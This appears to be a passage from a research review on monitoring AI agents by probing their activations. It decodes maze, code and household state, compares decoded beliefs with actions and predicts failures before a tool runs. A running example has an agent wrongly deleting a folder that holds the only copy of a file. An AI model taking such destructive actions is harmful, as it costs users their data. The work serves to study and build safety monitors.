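| Out of 100 moves | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the true grid | 2.7 | 21.3 |
| Wrong on the true grid but right on the decoded map | 1.3 | 12.8 |
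| Wrong on the decoded map | 9.9 | 21.5 |
| Wrong on the decoded map but right on the true grid | 8.6 | 13.1 |

When this agent's move conflicted with its decoded map, the map was usually wrong, so a monitor that flagged every such conflict would flag mostly good moves. On the largest grids, it would flag about 21 of every 100 moves. Of those, 13 would be good moves and 8 would be bad, out of 21 bad moves in total. On the smallest grids, nearly nine in ten flags would be false.

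The researchers also allowed for the blur by considering up to ten likely positions for the agent and the goal. The agent's moves then fitted the map better than they fitted the true grid. But a longer list of positions makes it easier for any move to fit, so this is weak evidence that the agent was planning under uncertainty.

Some bad moves can be explained without an error in the agent's internal map. One version of the maze had a key but no door to open. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its bad moves were towards the key.

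There is also no good evidence that the agent used the information the probe found. The researchers patched in activations from mazes where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, including attempts at the tokens the probe had read. Patching all layers together did change it. However, replacing every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so that result provides little evidence about where the map is or which parts of it matter.

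### Why a visible grid does not test memory

The agent never had to remember the maze, because each prompt included the grid again. A probe could therefore decode a perfect map at step 30 even if the agent had retained nothing from step 29. Similarly, if the folder-tidying agent received a fresh listing of every folder before each command, it wouldn't have to remember where files were and would have little chance to act on an outdated location.

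Arghal and colleagues chose this setup to avoid mistaking a poor memory for the lack of a goal. They had first tried a maze in which fog hid each cell until the agent came within three cells of it. Cells then stayed visible, and the prompt included the agent's earlier moves. GPT-OSS-20B still retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen, and raising its reasoning effort did not help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier model, avoided the walls but still retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had seen. The models' written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the current position and rarely with earlier moves.

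These were informal observations of models that are no longer the strongest, and the researchers did not decode any maps in the fog. They dropped the experiment closest to the folder example, in which an agent has to track something it can't currently see while a probe reads its activations.

### The same position in different words

Agents receive information in many formats, and a probe trained on one may not work on another. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B in a 5 × 5 grid without walls. Six prompt formats gave the same positions as coordinates, as a drawn grid or as prose. A linear model recovered the agent's and goal's positions better than chance at every layer, which is another reason to doubt that such maps are always nonlinear.

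But accuracy dropped sharply when Martorell trained the linear models on one format and tested them on another. The drops were smaller between closely related formats, such as two kinds of coordinates. Even at the last layer, where transfer was best, accuracy was clearly better than chance only on the original format.

Some individual numbers in the activations tracked position in all six formats. Martorell found 448 that varied with the agent's horizontal position and 258 that varied with its vertical position, but none that picked out a particular cell. Another 286 indicated whether the chosen move would bring the agent closer to the goal. The intact model reached the goal in 59% of runs, compared with 55% when Martorell silenced these 286 and 62% when Martorell silenced the ones for position. The agent therefore didn't need the information that generalised best across formats.

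A monitoring probe trained on plain folder listings could therefore fail when a tool returns the same locations as structured data. It should be tested on every format the agent's tools can produce.

The prompt's format also affects behaviour. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, found that Gemini solved 80% to 86% of small mazes when the prompt listed which cells were connected, but only 16% to 34% when it showed the maze as a grid. They conclude that models don't build a robust spatial model of the maze. But they tested only the models' answers, and a model could have misread the grid rather than failed to represent the maze afterwards.

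Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) report cleaner results in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table", and linear probes recovered the stated relation almost perfectly. When the activation space was reduced to a few dimensions, "above" and "below" pointed in opposite directions, and the sum of "above" and "right" pointed almost the same way as "above and right". The average similarity across four such combinations was 0.99 in the reduced space but only 0.40 in the full space. The sentences describe static scenes and no agent acts on them, so the results show that a model can encode a spatial relation it has just read, but not that it can track one through a task.

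### The state of a program under repair

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of working agents. It tested two mid-sized open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 programming tasks from the benchmarks SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. The models attempted each task up to ten times, for 22,714 runs in total. A typical run had 52 steps, including reading files and running tests, and only two of them were edits to the code.

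After every edit, the researchers saved a copy of the program and, outside the agent, checked it for four properties. They used the results to label all the activations up to the next edit, then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the activations. No task appeared in both the training and the test data. The table gives the AUC at the best of five layers.

| Property of the current program | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro |
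|---|---|---|---|---|
| It parses or compiles | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| It passes the benchmark's tests | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| It fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| It fails a test that passed at the start | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.50, so the real probes were picking up something in the activations. The probes for passing the tests also worked to some extent when trained on one benchmark and applied to the other, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 for Qwen and 0.65 to 0.67 for Laguna.

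These agents worked on large codebases and read only parts of them, whereas the maze agent saw its whole environment at every step. The results therefore come from conditions much closer to real use, but it is less clear what the probes were detecting.

### Difficulty, progress and test output

A probe could score well by recognising easy tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the program is correct at 70% of the readings from easy tasks and 20% of those from hard ones. A probe that detected only whether a task was easy would have an AUC of about 0.75. Keeping tasks separate between training and testing doesn't prevent this, because new tasks can look easy or hard in familiar ways. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal the problem either, since that also breaks the link between difficulty and success.

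The agent's progress through the task is an even simpler clue. The labels start before the first edit, when the program can't yet fail fewer tests than it did at the start or have broken one that used to pass. It normally can't pass the benchmark's tests either, since the task is to make it pass them. So for three of the four properties, the label before the first edit is almost always "no". If 40% of the readings come from that period and the program is correct at half of the others, a probe that detected only whether the agent had changed anything would have an AUC of about 0.79, even though it couldn't tell whether the change worked.

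Agents also run tests and read the results. If the last output showed that all the tests had passed, a probe might be detecting that message, like the folder probe that detects "move failed". Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the recent text would show how much information the activations add.

Comparing layers gives some indication of how much the probes rely on such clues. Qwen's probes for passing the tests had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.66 at the first layer, where the activations are still close to the plain word vectors, and 0.83 in the middle layers. So the model's processing makes this property much easier to read, although it could do the same for difficulty or progress. On SWE-Bench-Pro, the probes for whether the program compiles did almost as well at the first layer as at the best one, and on the other benchmark they were close to chance. SWE-Bench-Pro covers several programming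 languages, so these probes may have learned which languages produce more errors.

A better test would take attempts at the same task after the same number of edits, and compare those that had fixed the program with those that had not. Difficulty and progress would then be about equal in both groups. Silva and colleagues' public dataset has up to ten attempts per task, so it should contain many such pairs.

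### Predicting later edits

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the program's state at later steps. For Laguna, the AUC for predicting whether the program would pass the tests started at about 0.77 on SWE-Bench-Verified and 0.82 on SWE-Bench-Pro. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps ahead, then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60 up to 50 steps. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the agents represent edits up to about 25 steps before making them.

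Much of this could have a simpler explanation. A typical run of 52 steps contains two edits, so the program is often unchanged 25 steps later, and predicting its properties requires no foresight. The levelling-off also looks more like an effect of task difficulty than of planning, since a plan should be less informative about later steps, whereas a task that is hard now will still be hard 50 steps later. Testing the probes only where the property changes between the reading and the predicted step could separate these explanations.

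Silva and colleagues did not alter the activations, and they say their probes don't show whether the agent uses this information when it acts.

### A full state or what the goal requires

The maze probe located the agent and the goal more accurately than the walls, and the coding probes recovered summary properties of a whole program. In 2024, Li, Cao and Cheung addressed the question these results raise, whether a model keeps a full state or only as much as its goal requires.

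They used a text task in which an agent moves objects between containers until the arrangement matches a target. A summary of the state can leave out more or less detail, and they distinguished three levels:

- The most detailed summary keeps everything that determines what any action would do, such as the location of every object. It leaves out facts like the containers' names.
- A smaller one keeps only what determines the value of each action. Two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ can share the same summary if *Q*\*(*s*₁, *a*) = *Q*\*(*s*₂, *a*) for every action *a*, where *Q*\* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts optimally.
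- The smallest keeps only what determines the best next action.

For the folder-tidying agent, the most detailed summary would list which folder each file is in. The smallest might contain only the next step, such as "move report.csv to the archive".

Li, Cao and Cheung trained probes on the activations from which the model produced its next action. In models they had fine-tuned to do the task well, the probes were good at recovering facts in the two smaller summaries, such as which object to handle next and which objects were within reach. They could not accurately recover the location of every object. Fine-tuning raised the probes' scores for several goal-related facts by about 40 to 70 points on a 100-point scale where 0 is guessing, but raised their scores for object locations by less than 5 points.

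The locations were still in the model, at other tokens. In a fine-tuned Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters, probes recovered each object's location from the activations at its name, with a score of 96. Adding the activations from the point of decision did not improve that score, but it raised the score for whether an object was within reach from 42 to 92. The model seems to have combined an object's location with the agent's own position and kept the result.

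This fits the finding from the box task that a model doesn't store a full inventory of the boxes at the last token. Details stay at the tokens that mention them, and the tokens just before an action hold whatever the model has worked out for that action. When the researchers changed the task to make a previously irrelevant fact matter to the goal, the activations encoded that fact too.

A small summary of the state can be enough for an agent to act on. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes programs that keep an agent's state outside the model and discard old observations once they have extracted what matters. Different tasks needed different fields in that state. For a household task of finding an object and putting it somewhere, the program stored the agent's current location, the places already searched, the target location, what the agent was holding and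 the phase of the task. The agent relied on these records, since hiding a group of fields significantly lowered its success rate for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36 percentage points.

A monitor's designer should therefore probe for facts that the agent has a reason to work out. Before deleting the temporary folder, an agent may represent something like "this folder is finished" without representing where report.csv is. A probe for whether the folder is finished may then work better than a separate probe for each file. But that probe can't identify the file the agent has forgotten, so the monitor would still need to list the folder or search the transcript to find it.

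### Model size and frontier agents

None of these researchers decoded the state of a frontier agent. They read activations from Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-20B and the two coding models, including Qwen with 35 billion parameters. Martorell tested models of up to 90 billion parameters on the grid but lacked the memory and computing power to probe the larger ones. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* examines only the answers of Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat. Outside researchers can't read the activations of most frontier models, so evidence from those models would have to come from the companies that run them.

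It is hard to predict what probes would find in stronger models. In Martorell's grid, the success rate rose steadily with model size, and a stronger model may have a more accurate state to decode. But it may also rely more on retrieval or written reasoning, which would leave less for a probe to find at any one token. Size is unlikely to be the only factor. The two coding models were both mid-sized and ran in the same agent program, but the AUC for passing the tests was 0.10 higher for Qwen than for Laguna.

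## Wrong actions taken with the right information

Suppose a monitor could decode every file's location from the agent's activations without error, and raised an alarm whenever the decoded state differed from the real folders. In the folder example, it would catch an agent whose activations wrongly encoded report.csv as archived. If the activations correctly encoded the temporary folder and the agent deleted that folder anyway, the monitor would not raise an alarm, because the decoded state would match the real one. Such a monitor can catch only the bad actions that start from a wrong state, and recent experiments suggest that most bad actions don't.

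### Regret and its two parts

Okcu and colleagues measure how well an action fits the state decoded from the agent's own activations. Let *V*(*s*, *a*) be the value to the agent of taking action *a* in state *s*. The regret of an action is the value it gives up compared with the best action in that state:

regret(*s*, *a*) = max over *a*′ of *V*(*s*, *a*′) − *V*(*s*, *a*)

The probes give a probability for each state rather than a single answer, so the researchers average the regret using those probabilities. Writing E for this average,

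expected regret = E[max over *a*′ of *V*(*s*, *a*′)] − E[*V*(*s*, *a*)]

This splits exactly into two parts, *R* + *I*:

*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*V*(*s*, *a*′)] − E[*V*(*s*, *a*)]

*I* = E[max over *a*′ of *V*(*s*, *a*′)] − max over *a*′ of E[*V*(*s*, *a*′)]

*R* is the belief-action gap, the value an agent loses by not taking the action that is best given its own decoded state. *I* is the value of perfect state information, the amount the agent could expect to gain by learning the true state before choosing. *I* doesn't depend on which action the agent took.

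With invented values, the folder example has two states and two actions:

| | File in archive (80%) | File in temporary folder (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the temporary folder | 10 | −50 | −2 |
| Keep the temporary folder | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An agent that could check first would delete the folder in the first state and keep it in the second, for an average payoff of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. If the agent deletes it without checking, the expected regret is 9.2 − (−2) = 11.2. Of this, *R* is 6 − (−2) = 8 and *I* is 9.2 − 6 = 3.2. Most of the regret comes from choosing an action that was bad even given what the agent knew.

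Suppose the activations indicate a 98% probability that the file is in the archive. Deleting the folder then has an average value of 8.8, more than keeping it, so *R* is zero. *R* is still zero if the file is actually in the temporary folder and the agent destroys it. The belief-action gap therefore can't detect an error in tracking. Comparing the decoded state with the real folders can, but it can't detect an error in choosing, so a monitor needs both checks.

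### Before and after reasoning

In the maze, nobody knows what value the agent puts on each state, so Okcu and colleagues inferred the values from its moves. They gave each state a value *g* and adjusted these values until moves that led to higher-valued states were the ones the agent usually made:

*P*(*a*) = exp(*g*(state after *a*)) / Σ exp(*g*(state after *a*′)), summed over the four moves *a*′

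The method was applied to 3,194 moves by GPT-OSS-20B in 200 runs. For the "before" figures, the model had to choose a move straight from the prompt. The held-out rows cover states that the probes were not trained on.

| Moves | Expected regret | Belief-action gap (*R*) | Value of perfect state information (*I*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before reasoning | 0.681 | 0.467 | 0.214 |
| All, after reasoning | 0.582 | 0.268 | 0.314 |
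| Held-out, before reasoning | 0.700 | 0.316 | 0.384 |
| Held-out, after reasoning | 0.670 | 0.199 | 0.472 |

Reasoning made the agent's moves fit its decoded state better, but the decoded state became less precise. On held-out states, the probe correctly identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The improvement in *R* therefore didn't come from a clearer representation of the maze, at least not one that these probes could decode.

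The size of the improvement is uncertain because the inferred values are rough. They predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, and 45.2% after it. Okcu and colleagues fitted the two sets of values separately, so part of the fall in *R* may come from the second set describing the agent better. Since the values are inferred from the agent's own behaviour, an agent that consistently walked towards the wrong cell would show almost no gap. A small *R* means that an action is consistent with the agent's apparent preferences, which may be bad.

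### When the agent settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the choice formed. They cut off the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, forced an immediate answer at each, and recorded the probabilities of the four moves. They define action commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes.

Across 1,276 decisions, the model committed to a move at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning, after switching its preferred move six times on average. When the model clearly stated its choice in the written reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. A monitor that waits for the model to write down its decision would therefore often detect it late.

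When the model changed its preferred move, its reported state rarely changed too. At the same points, the researchers asked a copy of the model six factual questions, such as whether there was a wall to the left. In 161 cases, the preferred move went from a best move to a worse one. At least one answer changed between right and wrong in only 6 of these cases, and all six answers stayed right in 66. In three cases the researchers examined closely, the model correctly said that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way.

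However, adding the answers to a predictor that already used the model's confidence and progress improved its forecasts of when a good choice was about to turn bad.

The researchers edited the reasoning text to test what controls the move. They gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another. The model then gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move from the decision that supplied the prompt. Adding one sentence that said the second-choice move was correct usually changed the model's preference. The preference changed every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%.

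Editing activations had much less effect. When the researchers pushed the activations of the last 12 or so reasoning tokens towards a chosen move, the model switched to it in 3.6% of cases, the same as with a random push. When they replaced those activations entirely with ones from another decision, the model chose that decision's move 20.8% of the time. One likely reason for the small effect is that the model could still attend to all earlier tokens, including hundreds of tokens of unedited reasoning.

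### Asking about the facts and the action separately

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) provide the figures needed to estimate what share of an agent's errors a check of its state would catch, which the maze study doesn't give. They tested 17 fast systems, mostly decision models of a kind that developers call System One models. Such a model takes an agent's log and a list of permitted actions and returns a probability for each action without writing any text. For comparison, they tested GPT-6.1, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

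Each system chose the next action in 19,663 states, taken mainly from simulated households, text games, grid worlds and customer-service tasks. It also answered factual questions about each state, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was holding. The researchers kept the questions separate, so answering one couldn't help with another. They counted an action as correct if it was among the best available given the information in the log.

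In the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions occurred in states where the system had answered every factual question correctly. This share tended to grow with accuracy. More accurate systems misread the log less often, so bad choices made up a larger share of their remaining errors.

In customer-service tasks, the researchers edited one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. Four of the strongest fast systems answered every question about the edited records correctly, but they changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases.

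### How many errors a perfect fact-checker would catch

These results make it possible to work out what a state check could achieve at best. Imagine a monitor that knows the right answer to every factual question and flags any state where the system gets one wrong. For JEV, a hosted System One model from the company TypeSafe AI, the states divide as follows:

- all facts right and action right, 66.0%
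- all facts right and action wrong, 17.3%
- a fact wrong and action right, 10.4%
- a fact wrong and action wrong, 6.4%

The monitor would flag the last two groups, which make up 16.8% of states. Errors account for only 6.4 of those 16.8 percentage points, so 38% of the flags would be correct. JEV's errors make up 17.3 + 6.4 = 23.7% of all states, so the monitor would catch 6.4 / 23.7, or 27%, of them. Flagging the same number of states at random would catch about 17% of the errors.

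The same calculation for other systems shows how the check loses value as accuracy rises. Kev-9B and Gemma-4-31B are open-weight models.

| System | Actions correct | States flagged | Flags that are errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-9B | 62.6% | 40.0% | 48% | 51% |
| JEV | 76.3% | 16.8% | 38% | 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.1% | 11.2% | 32% | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 | 88.4% | 5.7% | 30% | 15% |

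Li and colleagues tested the model's knowledge of these facts by asking it questions rather than reading its activations. Answering a question can lead the model to work out facts it had not worked out when it chose its action, so a perfect decoder applied at the moment of choice might find more missing or wrong facts than the questions did.

The figures also depend on which facts the researchers asked about. With more questions, the monitor would catch at least as many errors but also raise more false alarms.

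When the researchers replayed the simulated tasks, they found that many actions marked wrong were as good as the ones marked right. For GPT-6.1, this was true of 34% of the errors it made with the right facts in the household tasks and 96% in the text game, so the 15% in the table is probably too low. Mistakes in some of the household location labels had the opposite effect, because they made systems appear to have misread facts that they had read correctly.

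The errors that a fact-checker catches can be more serious than the others. In the text game, 20% of the fast systems' errors after misreading a fact made the task impossible to finish, compared with 6% of their errors after reading the facts correctly. There was no such difference in the household tasks.

A second fast model might not catch the remaining errors. On 141 states, all 14 fast systems that chose correctly more than half the time read every fact correctly and still chose a wrong action. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number of such states would have been zero. GPT-6.1 chose correctly on 40% of these states.

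### Whether the facts determine the action

A wrong action after correct answers doesn't always mean that the system chose badly, because the questions may have left out a fact that mattered. Li and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't involve the model at all. Take all the states that have the same goal, the same rules and the same correct answers. The questions are sufficient if at least one action is right in every one of those states:

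*G*(*s*₁) ∩ *G*(*s*₂) ∩ … ∩ *G*(*s*ₙ) ≠ ∅

Here *G*(*s*) is the set of right actions in state *s*. Suppose the only question in the folder example is whether the last command succeeded. The answer could be "yes" whether report.csv is in the archive or still in the temporary folder. The right action is to delete the folder in the first case and to move the file in the second. No action is right in both, so an agent could answer the question correctly and have no way of knowing what to do.

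The test has to cover the whole group of states at once. If the right actions are {delete, list} in one state, {list, move} in another and {move, delete} in a third, each pair of states shares a right action, but no action is right in all three.

Most of the real states couldn't pass this test with certainty, so the researchers generated 1,200 that could. Each has four rules in order of priority, such as a refund policy, and a log that establishes eight facts. Four of the facts matter to the rules, and the others are distractions. The first rule whose condition holds determines the right action.

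JEV answered the relevant questions almost perfectly. When it received only a list of the facts, it chose the right action every time, but from the log it did so only 79.1% of the time. Adding the relevant facts to the end of the log raised this to 97.4%, while adding the irrelevant ones lowered it to 75.1%. In 125 of its 251 errors from the log, JEV skipped a rule that should have come first, and in 103 it acted on a fact that was true but irrelevant. In these cases the model failed to use information it could supply when asked, and a check of the facts would catch almost none of them.

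GPT-6.1 showed the opposite pattern. It made 86 errors and had answered all four relevant questions correctly in only 26 of them. A fact-checker would have caught the other 60, or 70%, compared with 15% on the main set of states. GPT-6.1 reasons before answering, which may help it apply the rules once it has the facts. The low figure for the main set may reflect gaps in the questions, strict marking, and tasks where the facts alone don't determine the right action. Given GPT-6.1's result, that figure doesn't show that state checks must fail for strong reasoning models.

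### Long tasks and activation readings

Frontier models can also diagnose a problem and then handle it badly over many steps. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 on managing an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, from unreliable weekly reports and explain each order in writing. The written explanations let the researchers grade the models' diagnoses.

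All four models named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Their costs differed far more, with scores ranging from 0.62 to −0.23 on a scale where 0 is a simple rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 is a near-ideal strategy using the same reports. The two models that scored below 0 named problems slightly faster than the other two.

In the runs with long-lasting problems, every model ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks it had diagnosed correctly. Some of these stockouts were unavoidable, since the problems that are easiest to notice are also the worst. The two lowest-scoring models ran out least often in those weeks, but they appear from their logs to have spent more on protection than it was worth. An alarm for wrong diagnoses would have missed both the avoidable stockouts and the overspending.

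These diagnoses come from what the models wrote. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) instead used linear probes on three open-weight models to decode their estimates of an opponent's strategy as they played simple games against an opponent whose strategy was fixed. The best reply to the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

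This is a large belief-action gap, but the probe may overstate what the model had inferred. The frequencies of the opponent's past moves are close to its strategy, and a simple predictor that used only the game record did nearly as well as the probe. The information was available, but the model may not have represented it as an estimate of the opponent's strategy. Sobotka and colleagues found the same pattern using the models' verbal estimates, which strengthens the evidence for the gap itself.

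*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines when four small models call a calculator or a search engine. It counts a tool as necessary if the model failed the problem at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, the models wrongly decided whether to call a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems. Probes could often detect both whether a tool was necessary and whether the model would call one, and in most of the wrong decisions these two readings disagreed.

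Not all of these mismatches are harmful. Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's wrong decisions in arithmetic were calculator calls it didn't need. The probe for necessity may also have learned to recognise hard problems, such as long multiplications, which it could do even if the model hadn't judged its own ability.

Similar gaps appear outside agent tasks. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other to get a gap of 53 points, but an AUC and a detection rate aren't on the same scale. A second reading of the activations, which may be more useful for monitoring, distinguished the hazards the model would report from those it would miss, with an AUC of 0.814.

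### Reading the next subgoal

If facts aren't enough, a monitor could also read what the agent is trying to do next. Li and colleagues tested the value of this information on 644 household states. Without added information, JEV chose the right action 71.6% of the time. Giving it the facts a planner would need, such as where it had last seen each object, added 5.3 points. Giving it the next subgoal, such as "fetch a needed object", added 16.3 points.

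When prompted for the subgoal, JEV gave the correct one in 66.8% of states. Of its 183 wrong actions, 22% involved a wrong fact, 41% involved correct facts but a wrong subgoal, and 37% occurred even though the facts and the subgoal were both correct. Checking the subgoal as well as the facts would therefore raise the share of errors caught from about 22% to 63%.

Flagging every unexpected subgoal wouldn't work for every model. GPT-6.1 gave the expected subgoal in only 35.2% of states but chose the right action in 95.3%, so the monitor would flag at least 60 good actions in every 100 states. Someone also has to work out the right subgoal for comparison, which is harder than listing a folder's contents.

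In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) read subgoals from activations instead. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B programming tasks with two to four parts, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting its items. They identified 122 attention heads whose outputs carry the next operation in a form that doesn't depend on the programming language. To read that operation, they added the outputs to the activations of a second run of the model, in which they prompted it to describe the operation taking place.

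The descriptions matched the next operation about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and over 90% of the time three tokens before the operation began. The researchers could also make the model carry out a different subtask in about 94% of cases by changing what a wider set of 250 heads read from the task description. They conclude that the model keeps rereading the task and comparing it with the work done so far, rather than carrying one stored goal forward. Models similarly look up an object's location when they need it.

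The prompts in these tests listed the subtasks in order, so a program could often work out the next one from the text. On 39 other tasks, where the model had to infer an unstated rule from examples, the descriptions were right only 36% of the time on average. Agents usually choose their own subgoals, so the method's accuracy on real agent tasks is uncertain. If it worked, a description such as "removing the empty temporary folder" could reveal a false assumption even when no probe could find the location of report.csv.

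### Reading the intended action

Probes can sometimes read an agent's choice of action before it starts reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained linear probes to predict whether two small reasoning models would call a tool. Before the first reasoning token, the AUC was above 0.90 on both benchmarks for both models. In one example, the user asks for a song but the only tool changes the volume. The right choice is fairly clear from such a request, so the probe may partly be detecting the kind of request.

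The maze agent's moves were much less settled at that stage. Early in its reasoning, the model gave its eventual move a probability of only about 0.35, and Arghal and colleagues could predict the next move far better after reasoning than before it. The best time to read an intended action therefore depends on the type of decision. A decision about whether to use a tool may be readable from the start, but the agent may not yet have chosen a move that requires working through a map.

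Esakkiraja and colleagues also had more success with editing activations than Okcu and colleagues did. Pushing the activations towards or away from a tool call reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, while pushing them in an unrelated direction reversed none. They applied the push to the prompt and throughout the reasoning, so it could influence what the model wrote before deciding. In the volume example, the altered model wrote a justification for setting the volume to 100 and then did so. Okcu and colleagues edited the activations at only a few tokens, after the reasoning had been written.

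Reading the intended action mostly saves a monitor time, because the command is visible before the tool runs. To tell whether the command is wrong, the monitor has to combine it with the facts and a rule about what those facts allow. Li and colleagues tried this on their generated states, using ordinary code to apply the rules to JEV's own answers about the facts. The code chose the right action 99.6% of the time, compared with 79.1% when JEV chose from the log.

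In the folder example, the rule could forbid the agent from deleting a folder that contains the only copy of a file. If the decoded state shows report.csv in the temporary folder, the monitor can flag the delete command even though the agent's information is correct. Such rules are easy to write for deleting files or issuing refunds, but much harder for deciding which part of a program to fix next.

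## Raising an alarm before an action and responding to it

A monitor can briefly hold an agent's command before the tool runs it. A monitor that reads activations could decide whether to raise an alarm in two ways. State comparison decodes particular facts from the activations, such as the location of report.csv, and checks them against a record of the environment. Failure prediction uses the activations to estimate how likely the agent is to make an error, without decoding those facts.

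### Comparing the decoded state with a record

In the folder example, state comparison would work like this:

1. The agent writes a command to delete the temporary folder, and the monitor holds it.
2. The monitor looks up which facts the command depends on, in this case which files might still be in the folder.
3. It decodes those facts from the activations, if necessary by asking a copy of the model what the folder contains.
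4. It compares them with a record, such as the tool results so far or a fresh listing of the folder.
5. If the two disagree, it raises an alarm.

Raising an alarm before an action requires access to the agent's activations, a decoder for each kind of fact, a program that identifies which facts each command depends on, and a record of the actual world state. Decoding helps mainly when that record is incomplete or slow to update.

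When the decoded state and the log disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. The agent may have lost track of a file, the decoder may have misread the activations, or the file may have moved since the last listing. The log and the activations can also agree but both be wrong, for example after a file move fails silently. Comparing states also misses wrong actions that the agent takes with correct facts, unless the monitor has a rule that covers them.

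The nearest published method is the propositional probes of Feng and colleagues, which produce statements that a program could compare with a record. They tested the probes on short passages in which nothing changed. The maze experiments did decode a working agent's surroundings, but when the map conflicted with the agent's move, the map was usually wrong. There is therefore little evidence for state comparison in working agents, and researchers have tested failure prediction much more.

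### Predicting failure from activations

Researchers build a failure predictor much like any other probe, except that the labels record whether each run, step or tool call was good or bad. While the agent runs, the predictor scores every step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Nobody has to list the relevant facts or keep a record of the environment. But the builders need many labelled failures from similar tasks, and an alarm doesn't identify what has gone wrong.

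A probe's training examples affect when it raises the alarm. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a paper on robot control, proposes that a probe trained on the steps after a failure learns what failed runs look like, which does not help it recognise runs that are about to fail. The paper therefore recommends training on the steps before the failure.

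To stop an agent from deleting files, a probe has to give its warning before the deletion starts. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes meant to warn that a model was about to get stuck in a repetitive loop. The probes gave a warning before most loops began in two models, Apertus and Llama. In a third, Mistral, they detected 99% of the failures, but usually after the loop had started.

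Some errors also give a probe nothing to read. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) counts a missing tool call as an error but notes that it has no tool-call tokens. Confident mistakes may be a bigger problem. If an agent wrongly represents report.csv as archived and deletes the temporary folder, the model's processing may look normal. Failure prediction would catch this error only if losing track of the file left some other trace, such as an unresolved error message.

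### Favourable results

*Goal-Drift Probes*, a study of agents that lose track of their objective, reports the highest score. Its agent used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator with tasks such as cleaning a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Linear probes predicted three steps ahead whether a run would fail, with an AUC of 0.989. The AUC averaged 0.99 on types of task left out of training, and probes on a second model, Llama-3-8B, scored 0.97 to 0.98.

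Failing runs may last longer, so a probe could do well by detecting the step number. The AUC stayed at 0.939 or higher after the researchers removed all information about step number that a linear method could read. On two sets of runs collected separately with new random seeds, the AUC fell to between 0.88 and 0.91. That is still good, but these runs used the same environment, so the drop could be larger in real deployments.

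Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes to stop runs that looked certain to fail. They tested three small models in a crafting game and a simulated shop. A probe read the last token of the agent's action in each of the first six rounds, and the researchers set the thresholds so that about 90% of runs that would have succeeded passed all six checks. Stopping the runs that failed a check saved 24.7% to 60.2% of the tokens, depending on the model and environment.

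The activations added useful information beyond token probabilities, text length and error messages. In one case, with 95% of successful runs preserved, the probe saved 41.6% of tokens, while a monitor that used only those other signals saved 9.9%. But on ALFWorld, with a Qwen model of the same size as in the goal-drift study, the early AUC was only 0.815. Predicting the outcome in the first few rounds is probably harder than predicting it three steps before the failure.

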